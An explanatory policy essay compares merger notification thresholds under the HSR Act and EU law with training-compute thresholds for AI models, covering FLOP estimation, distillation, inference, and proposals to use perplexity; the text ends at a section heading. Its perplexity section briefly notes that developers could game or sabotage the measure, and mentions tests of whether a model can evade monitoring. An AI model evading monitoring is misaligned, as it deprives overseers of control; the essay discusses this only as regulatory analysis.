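# Reporting large AI training runs above a compute threshold, and what merger notification teaches

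## What notification thresholds do in merger control and AI regulation

Merger control is the branch of competition law that lets a public authority examine a merger and, if it would harm competition, ask for changes or try to stop it. No authority has the staff to examine every deal, so merger laws commonly set a notification threshold, a size above which companies must report a deal before they complete it. Since 2023 several governments have set similar thresholds for artificial intelligence, based on the amount of computation used to train a model. A developer whose model exceeds the threshold takes on duties that usually include reporting to a public body.

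These AI rules are at most about three years old. The American merger threshold, under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976 (the HSR Act), has applied since 1978, and companies have had all that time to look for ways around it. It is therefore a natural case for studying what happens after a notification threshold becomes law, although mergers and training runs differ in important ways.

### Why merger law moved to advance notice

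Before 1976 the US government mostly enforced its merger law by suing companies that had already combined. Baer (1996), then head of the competition bureau at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two agencies that enforce American merger law, said this worked badly. El Paso Natural Gas, the only supplier of natural gas to California, dominated the debate in Congress. It had bought Pacific Northwest Pipeline, which had a line running north from New Mexico and wanted to sell its surplus gas to Californian customers. The Department of Justice sued, and after seven years the Supreme Court ordered El Paso to give the company up "without delay", but that took another ten years. By one estimate El Paso made $10 million for each year it kept the company.

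A company in that position had good reason to close quickly and litigate slowly. People in the field spoke of "midnight mergers", which the agencies heard about only once the deal was done. Baer cites a study of the years 1956 to 1971, when the government challenged 167 mergers but sought a preliminary injunction, a court order that freezes a deal until trial, in only 50 of them. Baer treats the other 70% or so as mergers the agencies found too late, which is probably a slight overestimate, since an agency can have other reasons not to seek an injunction. But the results of the lawsuits also suggest that the agencies often acted too late. The government won about 90% of its merger cases in roughly that period, yet a Professor Elzinga, who reviewed a sample of them, judged the remedy unsuccessful or deficient in 90%. Of the four successes Elzinga counted, three involved mergers that had never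 closed.

Antitrust lawyers compare undoing a completed merger to unscrambling eggs. Once two companies combine, they move staff around, sell plants, drop one set of trademarks and merge their technology. By the time a court rules, there may be no separate business left to restore.

In 1969, before the HSR Act, the FTC set up its own merger notice programme, but it had no power to make companies wait. They could report a merger and then close it while FTC staff were still gathering facts. The HSR Act fixed this by requiring companies above the threshold to give notice and then wait for a fixed time, called the waiting period, before closing.

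Baer's favourite example is another gas case, from 1995. Questar, the only company carrying gas to Salt Lake City, agreed to buy half of Kern River, the only realistic alternative. The FTC investigated before closing, found that the prospect of competition was already lowering prices, and authorised a lawsuit. The companies dropped the deal. Baer was defending the FTC's own programme and chose a case that suits it, but the case did take only months, compared with seventeen years for El Paso.

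### One deal from signing to closing

In a hypothetical but ordinary deal, a packaging manufacturer with annual sales of $400 million signs a contract on 4 May 2026 to buy a smaller one, which has assets of $40 million, for $150 million.

The lawyers start with the size-of-transaction test, which looks at the value of what the buyer will hold in the target after the deal. The FTC's *Revised Jurisdictional Thresholds for Section 7A of the Clayton Act* (2026) sets the threshold at $133.9 million, which the agency adjusts every year. The packaging deal is above it. If the buyer had been getting $130 million worth of the company, the two firms would not have had to file.

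Companies must report deals above $535.5 million regardless of their own size, unless an exemption applies. Between the two figures, a size-of-person test also applies. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), one side generally needs sales or assets of at least $267.8 million and the other at least $26.8 million. Here both companies meet the test, so they have to file.

To file, each manufacturer must swear that it has at least a letter of intent or an agreement in principle, and that it intends in good faith to complete the deal, according to the FTC's *What Is the Premerger Notification Program?* (2024). This spares the agencies from reviewing hypothetical mergers. On 18 May the two manufacturers send their forms to the FTC and the Department of Justice. The forms describe what each company sells and where the two overlap. The companies attach financial statements and some of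 their own planning documents about the deal, and the buyer pays a $35,000 fee. The agencies keep the filing confidential.

(Which form they use has itself been a matter for the courts. The FTC brought in a new one in February 2025. A federal district court threw it out a year later, and since 19 March 2026 the agencies have gone back to the old form, while still accepting the new one from anybody who prefers it.)

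The filing starts a waiting period, which is 30 days for most deals, so this one ends on 17 June. The manufacturers may not complete the deal before then. Staff at both agencies read the filing and check whether the companies compete. Either agency can extend the wait by demanding more information if it wants a closer look. If neither does, the companies can complete their deal on 18 June without ever receiving an approval.

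### The duty to report and the test of harm

Section 7 of the Clayton Act of 1914, not these dollar figures, determines whether the packaging merger is legal. That section, which appears in the U.S. Code as *Acquisition by one corporation of stock of another*, forbids an acquisition whose effect "may be substantially to lessen competition, or to tend to create a monopoly". The test has no minimum size, so a $60 million purchase of the only other hospital in town can break the law even if nobody had to report it. Two companies in unrelated businesses would both have to report a $5 billion merger, even if it was lawful.

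The duty to report a merger is separate from whether the merger is legal. Under the HSR Act, as it stands in the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, a company that files and waits can still be sued over the merger later, even if the agency took no action during the waiting period. A company that closes a reportable deal without filing is liable for a penalty even if the merger harmed no one. In 2024 the maximum was $51,744 for each day of the violation.

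This separation lets the threshold be crude. A price of $150 million is a poor guide to competition in packaging, but both companies know it on the day they sign. If the threshold misclassifies a deal, the only consequence is that the companies file unnecessarily or the agency has to find the deal by other means.

### What a training run is and how to size it

An AI model covered by these laws is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters. Training uses data to adjust the parameters so that the model gets better at its task, which for a language model is predicting text. A training run is the computation that does this, and its training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations it takes. Most of these are operations on floating-point numbers, so the usual unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP.

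The total is easy to confuse with a chip's speed, which engineers measure in operations per second. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) give the example of an Nvidia A100, a chip in wide use a few years ago, which can perform 312 trillion operations per second, or about 1.9 × 10²⁰ in a week. 10,000 of these chips would need a little over five weeks to reach 10²⁵ operations and about a year to reach 10²⁶. In practice they would take longer because chips do not always run at their rated speed, while newer chips would take less time.

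Developers can also work out the total in advance. A common rule of thumb for language models is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is training compute, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. The six comes from roughly two operations per parameter to process each token and four more to calculate how to adjust the parameters. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of data would need about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations. Both inputs are in the plan before the first chip starts work, much as a merger's price is in the contract before the deal closes.

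### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler argued that regulators should use this number to decide which models deserve attention, and to decide little else. They were then at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute in Oxford.

Heim and Koessler start from a chain of correlations. More training compute goes with lower loss, a measure of a model's prediction error, and researchers have charted this relationship closely enough to call it a scaling law. Lower loss tends to go with greater capability. A more capable model tends to carry more risk, partly because people can misuse it for more dangerous things and partly because more people will rely on it. These correlations are all loose. Some abilities appear in jumps while loss falls smoothly, and a few have got worse with scale. How much harm a capability does also depends on who wants to abuse it and how well society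 can defend itself. Heim and Koessler accept all this and call compute a very crude proxy for risk.

They still favour a compute threshold for practical reasons. Compute is easy to calculate, and a company that rents out chips can confirm how much a customer used without seeing the design of the customer's model. It also tracks spending fairly closely. They estimated in 2024 that the computing for a run of 10²⁵ operations cost about $7 million and for 10²⁶ about $70 million, excluding staff and earlier experiments, so a university group or a small start-up would normally fall well below the threshold. Above all, a developer can calculate the figure before training the model. A regulator would learn far more from a test of dangerous capabilities, but that requires at least a partly finished model.

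From this they conclude that a crude measure should trigger duties that are light and easy to drop again, such as notifying the government and running tests. The safeguards a developer has to keep should then depend on the test results. Other fields of regulation already work this way, including merger control with its HSR threshold. The EU's Digital Services Act, for example, uses a threshold of 45 million monthly users to identify the online platforms that must assess the risks they create.

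Hooker's 2024 paper questioned whether compute tracks risk at all and warned that thresholds based on it could soon be obsolete. Heim and Koessler, responding to that paper, argue that the criticism misjudges what the threshold is for. This seems partly right, because a bad proxy does limited damage if it only triggers a report. But their reply is a weaker answer to the problem of dangerous models that never reach the threshold. They also acknowledge that better methods, or a shift in importance away from the main training phase, could weaken the link between compute and risk, though they predicted that any such change would be gradual.

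A merger becomes hard to reverse once it closes, and the HSR waiting period comes directly before closing. AI training has no single point like this. A company can delete a model it has trained and kept to itself, but nobody can recall a model whose parameters have been posted online or stolen. Drafters of AI rules therefore have to decide which of these events the notice should come before. The first two sets of rules with compute thresholds, in the United States and the EU, also required notice without a waiting period, and in that respect they resemble the FTC's 1969 programme more than the HSR Act.

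### The compute thresholds in law

| Rule | Training compute | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | More than 10²⁶ operations; more than 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data | Revoked on 20 January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ FLOP | In force |
| California SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | More than 10²⁶ operations | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
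| South Korea AI Basic Act | 10²⁶ FLOP or more, a figure set by decree | In force since January 2026 |

Illinois's governor signed a similar law, SB 315, in July 2026, and it takes effect at the start of 2027.

President Biden issued the American order in October 2023, and President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office through *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (White House, 2025). Executive Order 14409 of 2026 gives the federal government a role in overseeing the most advanced models, but the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes that oversight as voluntary, without licensing or preclearance. The binding compute thresholds in the United States are therefore set by state law for now.

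The EU's threshold works slightly differently from the others because it treats training compute as weak evidence of the risk that concerns regulators. Under Article 51 of the AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" and therefore to pose what the Act calls systemic risk. The provider can try to show that its model poses no such risk, but the presumption stands if it does nothing. The HSR Act has no similar presumption, so a merger worth $134 million is not presumed to be harmful.

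The EU's threshold is a tenth of the others, and in 2024 that made a visible difference. In July of that year, according to Heim and Koessler, no developer had officially reported a model above 10²⁶ operations. One model available in the EU, Inflection-2, was officially above 10²⁵, and outside estimates put GPT-4, Gemini Ultra and a few others above that level too. But the compute used to train the largest models was growing about fourfold a year, and at that rate it increases tenfold in about twenty months.

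### Harmless large cases and harmful small ones

Any threshold a legislature sets will cover some large cases that do no harm and miss some small cases that do.

Merger notification thresholds catch many harmless deals and miss many harmful ones. By Baer's count, American companies reported 861 deals in fiscal year 1979 and 3,087 in fiscal year 1996, and the parties to each had to prepare a filing whether or not they had ever competed with each other. The harmful deals that thresholds miss include purchases of small or potential rivals. Pacific Northwest was worth buying because its gas might reach California, but a company's price may not reflect that kind of competitive threat.

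In AI, the harmless large case is a model that took a great deal of compute to train but turns out to be unremarkable. The harmful small case is more worrying, and biology is the standard example. Heim and Koessler report that specialised tools for tasks such as predicting protein shapes generally need about a hundred times less compute than general-purpose models, so a threshold set for chatbots is far too high to cover them. Executive Order 14110 set a separate threshold for biological models, a thousand times lower. Heim and Koessler doubted that this would work well, because so many laboratories have enough computing power that a low threshold could cover a large number of them, and because data quality matters much more than the amount of compute for these tools.

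Lowering a threshold therefore reduces misses but increases false alarms, and whether that is worthwhile depends on the burden a false alarm imposes. For the two packaging companies, the burden is $35,000, some legal work and a month, on a deal worth $150 million. A legislature can set a low threshold when the burden is that small. If crossing the threshold also obliges a developer to run evaluations and harden its security, as in the EU, the burden for each harmless model caught is much larger. Heim and Koessler conclude that, other things being equal, the stricter the duties, the higher the threshold should be.

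## Choosing what to measure

A drafter has to choose what to measure before setting a threshold. Merger laws mostly use the value of the deal, the size of the companies, or their annual sales (called "turnover" in Europe). None of these quantities measures competition, and each misses a different set of deals.

### Turnover and price

The European Union uses turnover. Under the main test in its merger regulation, merging companies must notify the European Commission if their combined worldwide turnover is above €5 billion and at least two of them each have turnover above €250 million in the EU. Turnover is a useful measure because auditors have already checked it and lawyers can't change it by rewriting the contract. It is also broken down by country, so it shows which authorities have a reason to care about the merger.

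In February 2014 Facebook agreed to buy the messaging service WhatsApp for about $19 billion. WhatsApp had about 450 million monthly users but charged them almost nothing, and its 2013 revenue was only about $10 million. The deal therefore fell well short of the EU test, although it was one of the largest technology acquisitions up to that time. The Commission reviewed it only because Facebook asked for a single EU review, which companies can do if at least three member states could examine the deal under their own laws. The Commission cleared the deal that October. WhatsApp's sales in Germany were too small for the German authority to review the deal.

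American law did not have this problem, because the $19 billion price was far above any HSR threshold. The FTC reviewed the deal in 2014 and let it close. In 2020 it sued to undo the purchase, and a district court rejected the case in November 2025. The price test served its purpose of bringing the deal to an authority in time, regardless of what the authority then decided.

The purchase price is a better measure than turnover for young companies with large prospects and few sales. Turnover measures only what customers paid last year, while the price reflects what the buyer expects to gain, whether from new customers or from the disappearance of a rival.

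In 2017, Germany and Austria added deal-value tests to their turnover tests. In Germany, a company now has to report a deal worth more than €400 million even if the target sells next to nothing there, provided that the parties' combined worldwide turnover exceeds €500 million and one of them has substantial German sales. Austria set its deal-value threshold at €200 million. Because a price, unlike turnover, is not tied to a place, both countries also had to require that the target have significant operations in the country. That condition is vaguer than a price threshold. For a free app it might mean counting users, and the two authorities had to publish joint guidance on how to judge it.

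Price can also be less definite than it looks. Facebook paid for WhatsApp mostly in its own shares, which rose, so the deal was worth nearly $22 billion when it closed. The $3 billion change didn't matter for a deal of that size, but a much smaller change could decide whether a deal near €400 million is reportable. Other contracts promise the seller extra payments if sales reach a target. If the parties have not settled a price, the HSR rules require the buyer's board to estimate the fair market value in good faith.

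### Assets missing from the books

The US size-of-person test, which applies to deals between $133.9 million and $535.5 million, has a version of the WhatsApp problem. A manufacturer with $26.8 million in either sales or assets is a reportable target for a large buyer. For other companies, sales count only if they reach $267.8 million. If sales are lower, the test depends on total assets, which the parties take from the target's latest regular balance sheet.

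Suppose a large software company pays $400 million for a smaller one that runs an online design tool. The target has $30 million in sales and $12 million in assets, mostly cash and office equipment. Neither company has to file a merger notification, but both would if the price were $540 million.

The target is worth $400 million because of its code, its brand and what its engineers know. Under American accounting rules, a company that develops such things itself mostly records the spending as an expense in the year it occurs, so very little of their value appears on the balance sheet. If it buys them from somebody else, they are recorded as assets. The test therefore treats two equally valuable companies differently depending on whether they developed or bought what they own.

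In *Competition Enforcement and Accounting for Intangible Capital*, Kepler, McClure and Stewart found that leaving intangible assets out of the calculation has exempted thousands of American acquisitions from the duty to report. Buyers in these deals tended to have higher price markups afterwards, and in the drug industry the two companies were more likely to be working on overlapping projects. This suggests that the unreported deals were not all harmless, but it does not prove that the authorities would have stopped many of them, since higher markups can have innocent causes, such as lower costs.

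Adding a second test narrows a notification rule if a deal must meet both tests, and widens it if either is enough. In the United States, a mid-sized deal must pass the size-of-person test as well as the price test, whereas a deal in Germany can qualify on either its value or turnover. Drafters of AI laws face the same choice.

### What the EU counts

A law that uses training compute also raises the question of which computation belongs to which model. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give the most detailed official answer. They do not bind developers, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

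The Commission chose compute partly because it combines the number of parameters and the amount of data in one figure. One of its examples is a language model with 600 million parameters, trained on 36 trillion tokens using about 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP. Another has 3.8 billion parameters, so it would rank higher by parameters alone, but it was trained on only 3.3 trillion tokens and used less compute, 7.5 × 10²² FLOP.

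To decide whether a model crosses 10²⁵ FLOP, the developer calculates the model's cumulative training compute. As a general rule, this includes all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities. The Commission says methods change too quickly for a complete list of what counts, but it does settle a number of cases.

| Computation | Does it count? |
|---|---|
| Anything that directly updates the model's parameters | Yes |
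| Generating training data that is not publicly accessible | Yes, including data the developer discards |
| Generating data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Training a parent model used in distillation | No |
| Training reward models and other auxiliary models | No |
| Failed or exploratory experiments from which only people learn | No |
| Evaluations and other purely diagnostic tests | No |
| Recomputing intermediate results to save memory | No |

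(The compute behind any existing parameters that a developer builds into a new model also counts, which matters for split training runs.)

Synthetic data is training material that an AI model has produced. If a developer generates 100 private samples and trains on the best ten, the computation for all 100 counts, because the developer had to generate them all to find the best ten. In distillation, a smaller model learns to imitate a larger parent model. A reward model scores another model's answers during reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that strengthens high-scoring behaviour.

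There are practical reasons for the exclusions. A developer who trains on text from the web can't tell how much of it came from somebody else's chatbot, let alone how many operations that took. Experiments may improve every later model a company makes, and it is hard to see how to divide their computation among those models. Accountants leave know-how developed in-house off the balance sheet for much the same reasons. The Commission excludes computation that improves a model "only through lessons learnt by humans", and those lessons are an intangible asset in the ordinary sense.

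### Two ways to estimate the total

The Commission lets developers use any method whose result is, in their best judgement, accurate to within 30%, and expects them to document their assumptions. It describes two methods. The first works from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

Here N is the number of chips, L is how long they run in seconds, H is each chip's peak speed in operations per second, and U is utilisation, the share of that peak the chips achieve.

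The second method uses the model's design. A developer multiplies the number of passes through the model during training by the operations in each pass. For some language models, this is roughly 6 × parameters × training tokens, the rule of thumb introduced earlier.

That rule gave 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP for a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens. The hardware formula gives the same total for a run of about 66 days on 16,000 Nvidia H100 chips at 40% utilisation. Each chip has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second, so at that utilisation they perform about 6.3 × 10¹⁸ operations per second together. Even if the true figure were 30% lower, it would be 2.5 × 10²⁵, far above the EU threshold, so the developer can be sure that its model exceeds it.

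The Commission recommends the shortcut only for some "dense" models, which use every parameter for every token. Many large models are now sparse, so they use only some of their parameters for each token. If a sparse model has a trillion parameters but uses 50 billion for each token, putting the full trillion into the formula overstates the compute about twentyfold.

Suppose a developer's best estimate is 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. This is below the 10²⁵ threshold, but a 30% margin runs from 6.3 × 10²⁴ to 1.17 × 10²⁵, so the developer can follow the estimating rules and still have a model above the threshold. Any estimate between about 7.7 × 10²⁴ and 1.43 × 10²⁵ has a margin that includes 10²⁵, and the top of that range is nearly double the bottom. A 30% margin on the main HSR threshold would be about $40 million either way, which is more uncertainty than merger lawyers would be comfortable with.

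The margin is reasonable for an estimate that a developer makes before training, when it can't know how often chips will fail or how long the later stages will last. It is harder to justify after training, since the developer has logs. A reporting rule could allow a rough forecast first and require a tighter figure later. It could also require developers to report whenever the top of their margin crosses the threshold, which would lead to a few unnecessary filings.

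Merger control has a safeguard against false figures that AI training lacks. The buyer wants a lower price and the seller wants a higher one, so the contract price is a figure that both have accepted and the buyer has to pay. Both may want to avoid a filing, but a false price would still cost one of them money. A developer measures its own compute, and no party with opposing interests has to agree to the figure.

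A company that rents out chips comes closest to filling that role. It knows how many chips the customer used and for how long, but it may not know the utilisation or the precision, meaning how many bits the chips use to represent each number. The Commission counts operations the same way at every precision, yet an H100 can do roughly twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones. Vladimir Nesov, in a comment on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), put the ratio at 4.4 for Nvidia's newer Rubin chips. An outsider with perfect records of chips and hours could therefore be wrong about the total by a factor of two or four. If a developer owns its data centres, there are no rental invoices to check. A duty to keep training logs is thus probably worth more to a regulator than a more exact formula.

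### Capability that training compute misses

The clearest omission in the EU's accounting is the compute used to train the parent of a distilled model. Suppose the developer of the 400-billion-parameter model uses it to generate 5 trillion tokens of private training text for a new 40-billion-parameter model. Training the new model takes 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Generating the text takes about two operations per parent parameter for each token, or 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which also counts. The total of 5.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP is about half the threshold. The 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP used to train the parent does not count, although most of the new model's ability may come from it.

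Epoch AI, a research group, discussed this problem with writers from Google DeepMind's policy newsletter. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of BERT's performance with 40% fewer parameters and about 3% of the compute. Distillation has since become standard at leading companies because small models are cheaper to run. Meta distilled the smaller Llama 4 models from a much larger one, Behemoth.

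If a law counted the parent model's compute toward a distilled model's total, a model small enough to run on a phone could face duties meant for the most powerful systems in the world. A developer that distils another company's model may also not know how much compute went into it. And the parent has usually crossed the threshold itself, so the regulator already knows about it. Excluding the parent's compute causes real problems when the parent never reaches the market, or when it belongs to a company outside the regulator's reach. A modest fix would be to keep the parent's compute out of the total but require a developer that does report to name the parent.

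Adding up FLOP also gives each one equal weight, however much it improves the model. Language models first learn to predict text, in a stage called pretraining. According to Epoch AI, this stage took 90–99% of the compute when EU legislators drafted the AI Act. Developers then found that a relatively small amount of later training in step-by-step reasoning could greatly improve results. Epoch AI compared OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, a reasoning model probably built on it. GPT-4o scored 48% on a set of very hard science questions and 50% on difficult mathematics problems, while o1 scored 77% and 95%. Epoch AI's best guess is that the extra training took less than a tenth of the compute used to pretrain GPT-4o. Part of the gain came from letting o1 think for longer before answering, rather than from the extra training.

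That extra thinking is computation at the time of use, which engineers call inference. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) points out that none of the main thresholds counts it. A user can get better answers from the same model by letting it reason longer or running it many times, and can give it tools such as a web browser or a place to run code. This would all be difficult to include in a notification threshold, because training is one project with a plan and a budget, while inference happens afterwards in millions of separate sessions, many of them run by other companies. No total exists on the day the developer would have to file. Ansari seems right to conclude that training thresholds remain useful for initial screening but that other rules are needed for the period after release.

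*Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (Radar Digital, 2026) reports a December 2026 disclosure by Anthropic that most of the Claude models released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP, including some that set new performance records. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish clarified that the figure includes the later stages of training, backslashN reported. Nesov noted that the largest models may have used more, since the claim covers only "most" of them. Even so, a threshold of 10²⁶, as in California and New York, apparently misses the majority of one leading company's new models. Better methods explain much of this and will keep lowering the compute needed, which is a reason to revisit the threshold regularly. The EU's lower threshold probably still catches many of these models.

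### Revenue and the company as a whole

California's SB 53 uses both compute and revenue. A company that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations is a "frontier developer" and has some duties, such as reporting serious incidents. It must also publish a safety framework if it and its affiliates had combined revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. New York's RAISE Act uses the same revenue figure.

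Revenue is easy to verify, and the test spares universities and young companies from paperwork designed for much larger firms. But it has the same weakness as turnover in merger control. Investors can pay for a very large training run years before customers do. OpenAI reportedly had about $28 million in revenue in 2022, the year it finished training GPT-4. Because SB 53 joins the two tests with "and", a company with so little revenue would escape the duty to publish a framework however much compute it used. The revenue test is a sensible way to decide who can afford heavy duties, but it would be a poor way to decide who has to send a one-page notice.

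California had already tried other combinations in SB 1047, a bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, traces the changes. In May 2024 the bill covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. To catch efficient models, it also covered any model that could reasonably be expected to perform as well as a 2024 model of that size. Within a few months, after complaints that the bill would stifle innovation, legislators replaced this alternative with a requirement that the training also cost more than $100 million at market prices for computing. Training above 10²⁶ already cost more than that, so the new condition made no difference at first, but it would have exempted more and more models above 10²⁶ as computing became cheaper.

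Another option is to regulate the company instead of measuring each model. Epoch AI lists this among its suggestions because it avoids arguments about which kinds of compute to include. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan made a fuller case in a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, with annual spending on AI research and development as one possible trigger. Such a trigger would cover the failed experiments, the reward models and the unreleased parent models. It would also cover risks that do not come from any single model, such as poor security across a laboratory.

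A test based on company size can't determine when a notice is due. Merger law has always had size tests for companies, but a large company files only when it has agreed to a particular deal, which the authority can then examine before it closes. An AI law that relied on company size alone would produce annual reports but no notice of the next training run. To get that notice, the law would also have to name an event, such as the start of a run above some compute threshold. A company test would also cover a large bank that spends heavily on AI for fraud detection, unless the law carefully defined which spending counts. Company size therefore works best as a test for standing duties, and compute is still needed to determine when a notice is due.

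### Perplexity

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that developers should measure progress by comparing their models' perplexity and use it to inform shared safety standards.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. For each token, the model gives a probability to every possible next token. Take the probability it gave to the one that actually came next, calculate the negative logarithm, and average this over the whole text:

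log-perplexity = −(1/n) × Σ log p(token i)

where n is the number of tokens. A perfect predictor would score zero. With natural logarithms, a model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would score about 0.69. Researchers also call this average the loss, and it is the same quantity whose smooth decline with more compute produced the scaling laws.

Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.7, and proposed that developers commit not to cross an agreed limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they reach a specific milestone in their ability to understand and monitor AI. These voluntary limits on development would be much more demanding than a duty to report, but perplexity could also be used to trigger a report. Its large advantage over compute is that if a company finds a method that gives the same predictive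 ability with a third of the computation, its FLOP count falls but its perplexity does not change. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a staff member of METR, which evaluates AI models, who preferred perplexity to compute for this reason.

Comparing companies is awkward because they divide text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, noted that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with negative logarithms adding up to 90 in each case. If one divides the passage into 130 tokens and the other into 180, their averages per token are 0.69 and 0.50, so the second looks far better although its predictions are no better. Dividing by the number of characters instead would remove this distortion, and OpenAI staff replied that an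 adjustment was not hard. Choosing the test text is harder, because a regulator would need a sample that no developer had trained on, and would have to keep it secret and replace it from time to time.

Another worry is that developers could game the measure. In the discussion under Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman argued that a developer could easily make perplexity worse while barely harming the abilities it cares about. Davidmanheim thought most other plausible measures were easier to game, but agreed that a developer could trivially sabotage a model's performance on a known text.

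The most serious objection is that perplexity describes a model only as it stands after pretraining. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, accepts that perplexity is an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be at that point, but rejects it as the sole basis for a limit because it takes no account of reinforcement learning. Some of the figures strongly support this objection. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss, Radar Digital reported, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than its reasoning model o3, yet scored 137 against o3's 149. Small gaps deserve little weight, because the two companies measure loss on different texts and the capability scores come from differing test conditions, but the comparison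 within each company is still informative.

OpenAI's chart supports Kaplan's point. As Mowshowitz observes, it puts GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 close together, although almost three years of rapid progress separate them. A rule based on perplexity would have treated them as nearly the same model. Kaplan also warns that a limit on pretraining alone would encourage companies to do more reinforcement learning, which could bring its own alignment risks. A reporting duty would have the same effect, to a lesser degree, if companies disliked it enough to avoid it. Compute is a better measure in this respect, at least under the EU's rules, because reinforcement learning compute counts toward the total.

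Perplexity is also a result, so a developer can measure it only after training the model. Developers can forecast it using scaling laws, but the forecast depends on the company's unpublished research, which a regulator would struggle to check. Anthropic's counterproposal has this problem to a greater degree. It would combine tests of the finished model's capabilities, tests of whether the model can evade monitoring, and an assessment of how much AI contributes to building its successors, with independent evaluators inside the companies. A regulator would learn far more from this than from a FLOP count, but most of the information would arrive too late to serve as notice that a large training run is about to begin.

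## How firms behave just below a threshold

A company that knows where the threshold is can plan around it. Suppose two manufacturers are about to agree on a price of $135 million, when American law requires a filing above $133.9 million. Cutting the price by $1.2 million would spare them the filing and the wait. For most pairs of companies, that wouldn't be worth $1.2 million. But if these two are the only makers of some product, a filing could lead the authority to block the deal, and the cut starts to look worthwhile. Restructuring a deal to escape a filing is unlawful, so they would be taking a legal risk. The companies with the most to gain from staying below the threshold are often the ones an authority would most want to hear from.

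A threshold can also change which mergers firms attempt, even if nobody adjusts a price. Two rivals may never attempt a merger if they expect an authority to read about it in a filing and sue. If the legislature then raises the threshold above the size of their deal, the merger becomes worth trying.

Price adjustments produce bunching, an unusual concentration of deals just below the threshold, usually with a gap just above it. Lost deterrence is easier to see when the threshold moves, because economists can then compare newly exempt deals with those that companies still had to report.

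### The higher threshold of 2001

In February 2001 the main American threshold for reporting mergers rose from $15 million to $50 million, while the legal test for a harmful merger stayed the same. Wollmann used the change as a natural experiment in *Stealth Consolidation* (*American Economic Review: Insights*, 2019). Deals worth $50 million or more needed a filing both before and after the change, but many smaller deals no longer did. Wollmann followed both groups from 1994 to 2011 in a commercial database that lists mergers whether or not the companies reported them to the government.

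The *Online Appendix to “Stealth Consolidation”* (2018) gives yearly averages for the two groups, leaving out 2001 itself.

| Average per year | 1994–2000 | 2002–2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Newly exempt deals: mergers | 2,128 | 1,595 |
| Newly exempt deals: filings | 1,732 | 5 |
| Newly exempt deals: investigations | 160 | 12 |
| Deals still reportable: mergers | 1,536 | 1,271 |
| Deals still reportable: filings | 1,240 | 950 |
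| Deals still reportable: investigations | 286 | 250 |

Before the change the agencies investigated about 7.5% of the smaller mergers. Afterwards they investigated about 0.75%, a fall of 90%. For the larger mergers the rate hardly moved, from 19% to 20%. The agencies had kept their power to investigate small deals but had lost their main way of finding out about them. (The 12 is partly a guess. Wollmann had no FTC figure for investigations of unreported deals, so he doubled the Justice Department's. The guess would have to be very wrong to change the picture.)

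The number of mergers fell in both groups after the boom of the late 1990s, so the totals do not show whether companies responded to the exemption. Wollmann therefore separated horizontal mergers, which are between companies in the same industry, from all others. Companies in unrelated businesses already had little to fear from a merger review. If the exemption had only saved companies paperwork, both kinds of merger should have responded in much the same way.

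The calculation compares four changes:

effect = (H₁ − N₁) − (H₂ − N₂)

H is the change in the number of horizontal mergers after 2001 and N is the change in the number of other mergers. Subscript 1 marks the newly exempt deals and subscript 2 marks those that remained reportable. Subtracting N₁ removes whatever affected small mergers in general, such as the end of the boom. Subtracting the second bracket removes any economy-wide shift towards buying competitors.

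The result was about 324 extra horizontal mergers a year. Wollmann also reran the calculation without deals above $150 million, since a very large merger is a poor comparison for a $40 million one, and found a relative rise in horizontal mergers of about 21%. Without the software industry, the rise was about 25%. Neither version showed a relative rise among the deals that companies still had to report, which is what one would expect if the exemption was the cause.

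At 324 a year, firms bought about 3,240 companies in their own industry over ten years. These companies had average annual sales of only about $15 million, but their combined annual sales were roughly $50 billion. *The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act at Fifty*, which compares more and less exposed industries over the following two decades, also finds a shift towards same-industry deals, repeat buyers and larger deals. We would not expect the shift towards larger deals if companies were simply hiding below the threshold.

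### Whether the extra mergers did harm

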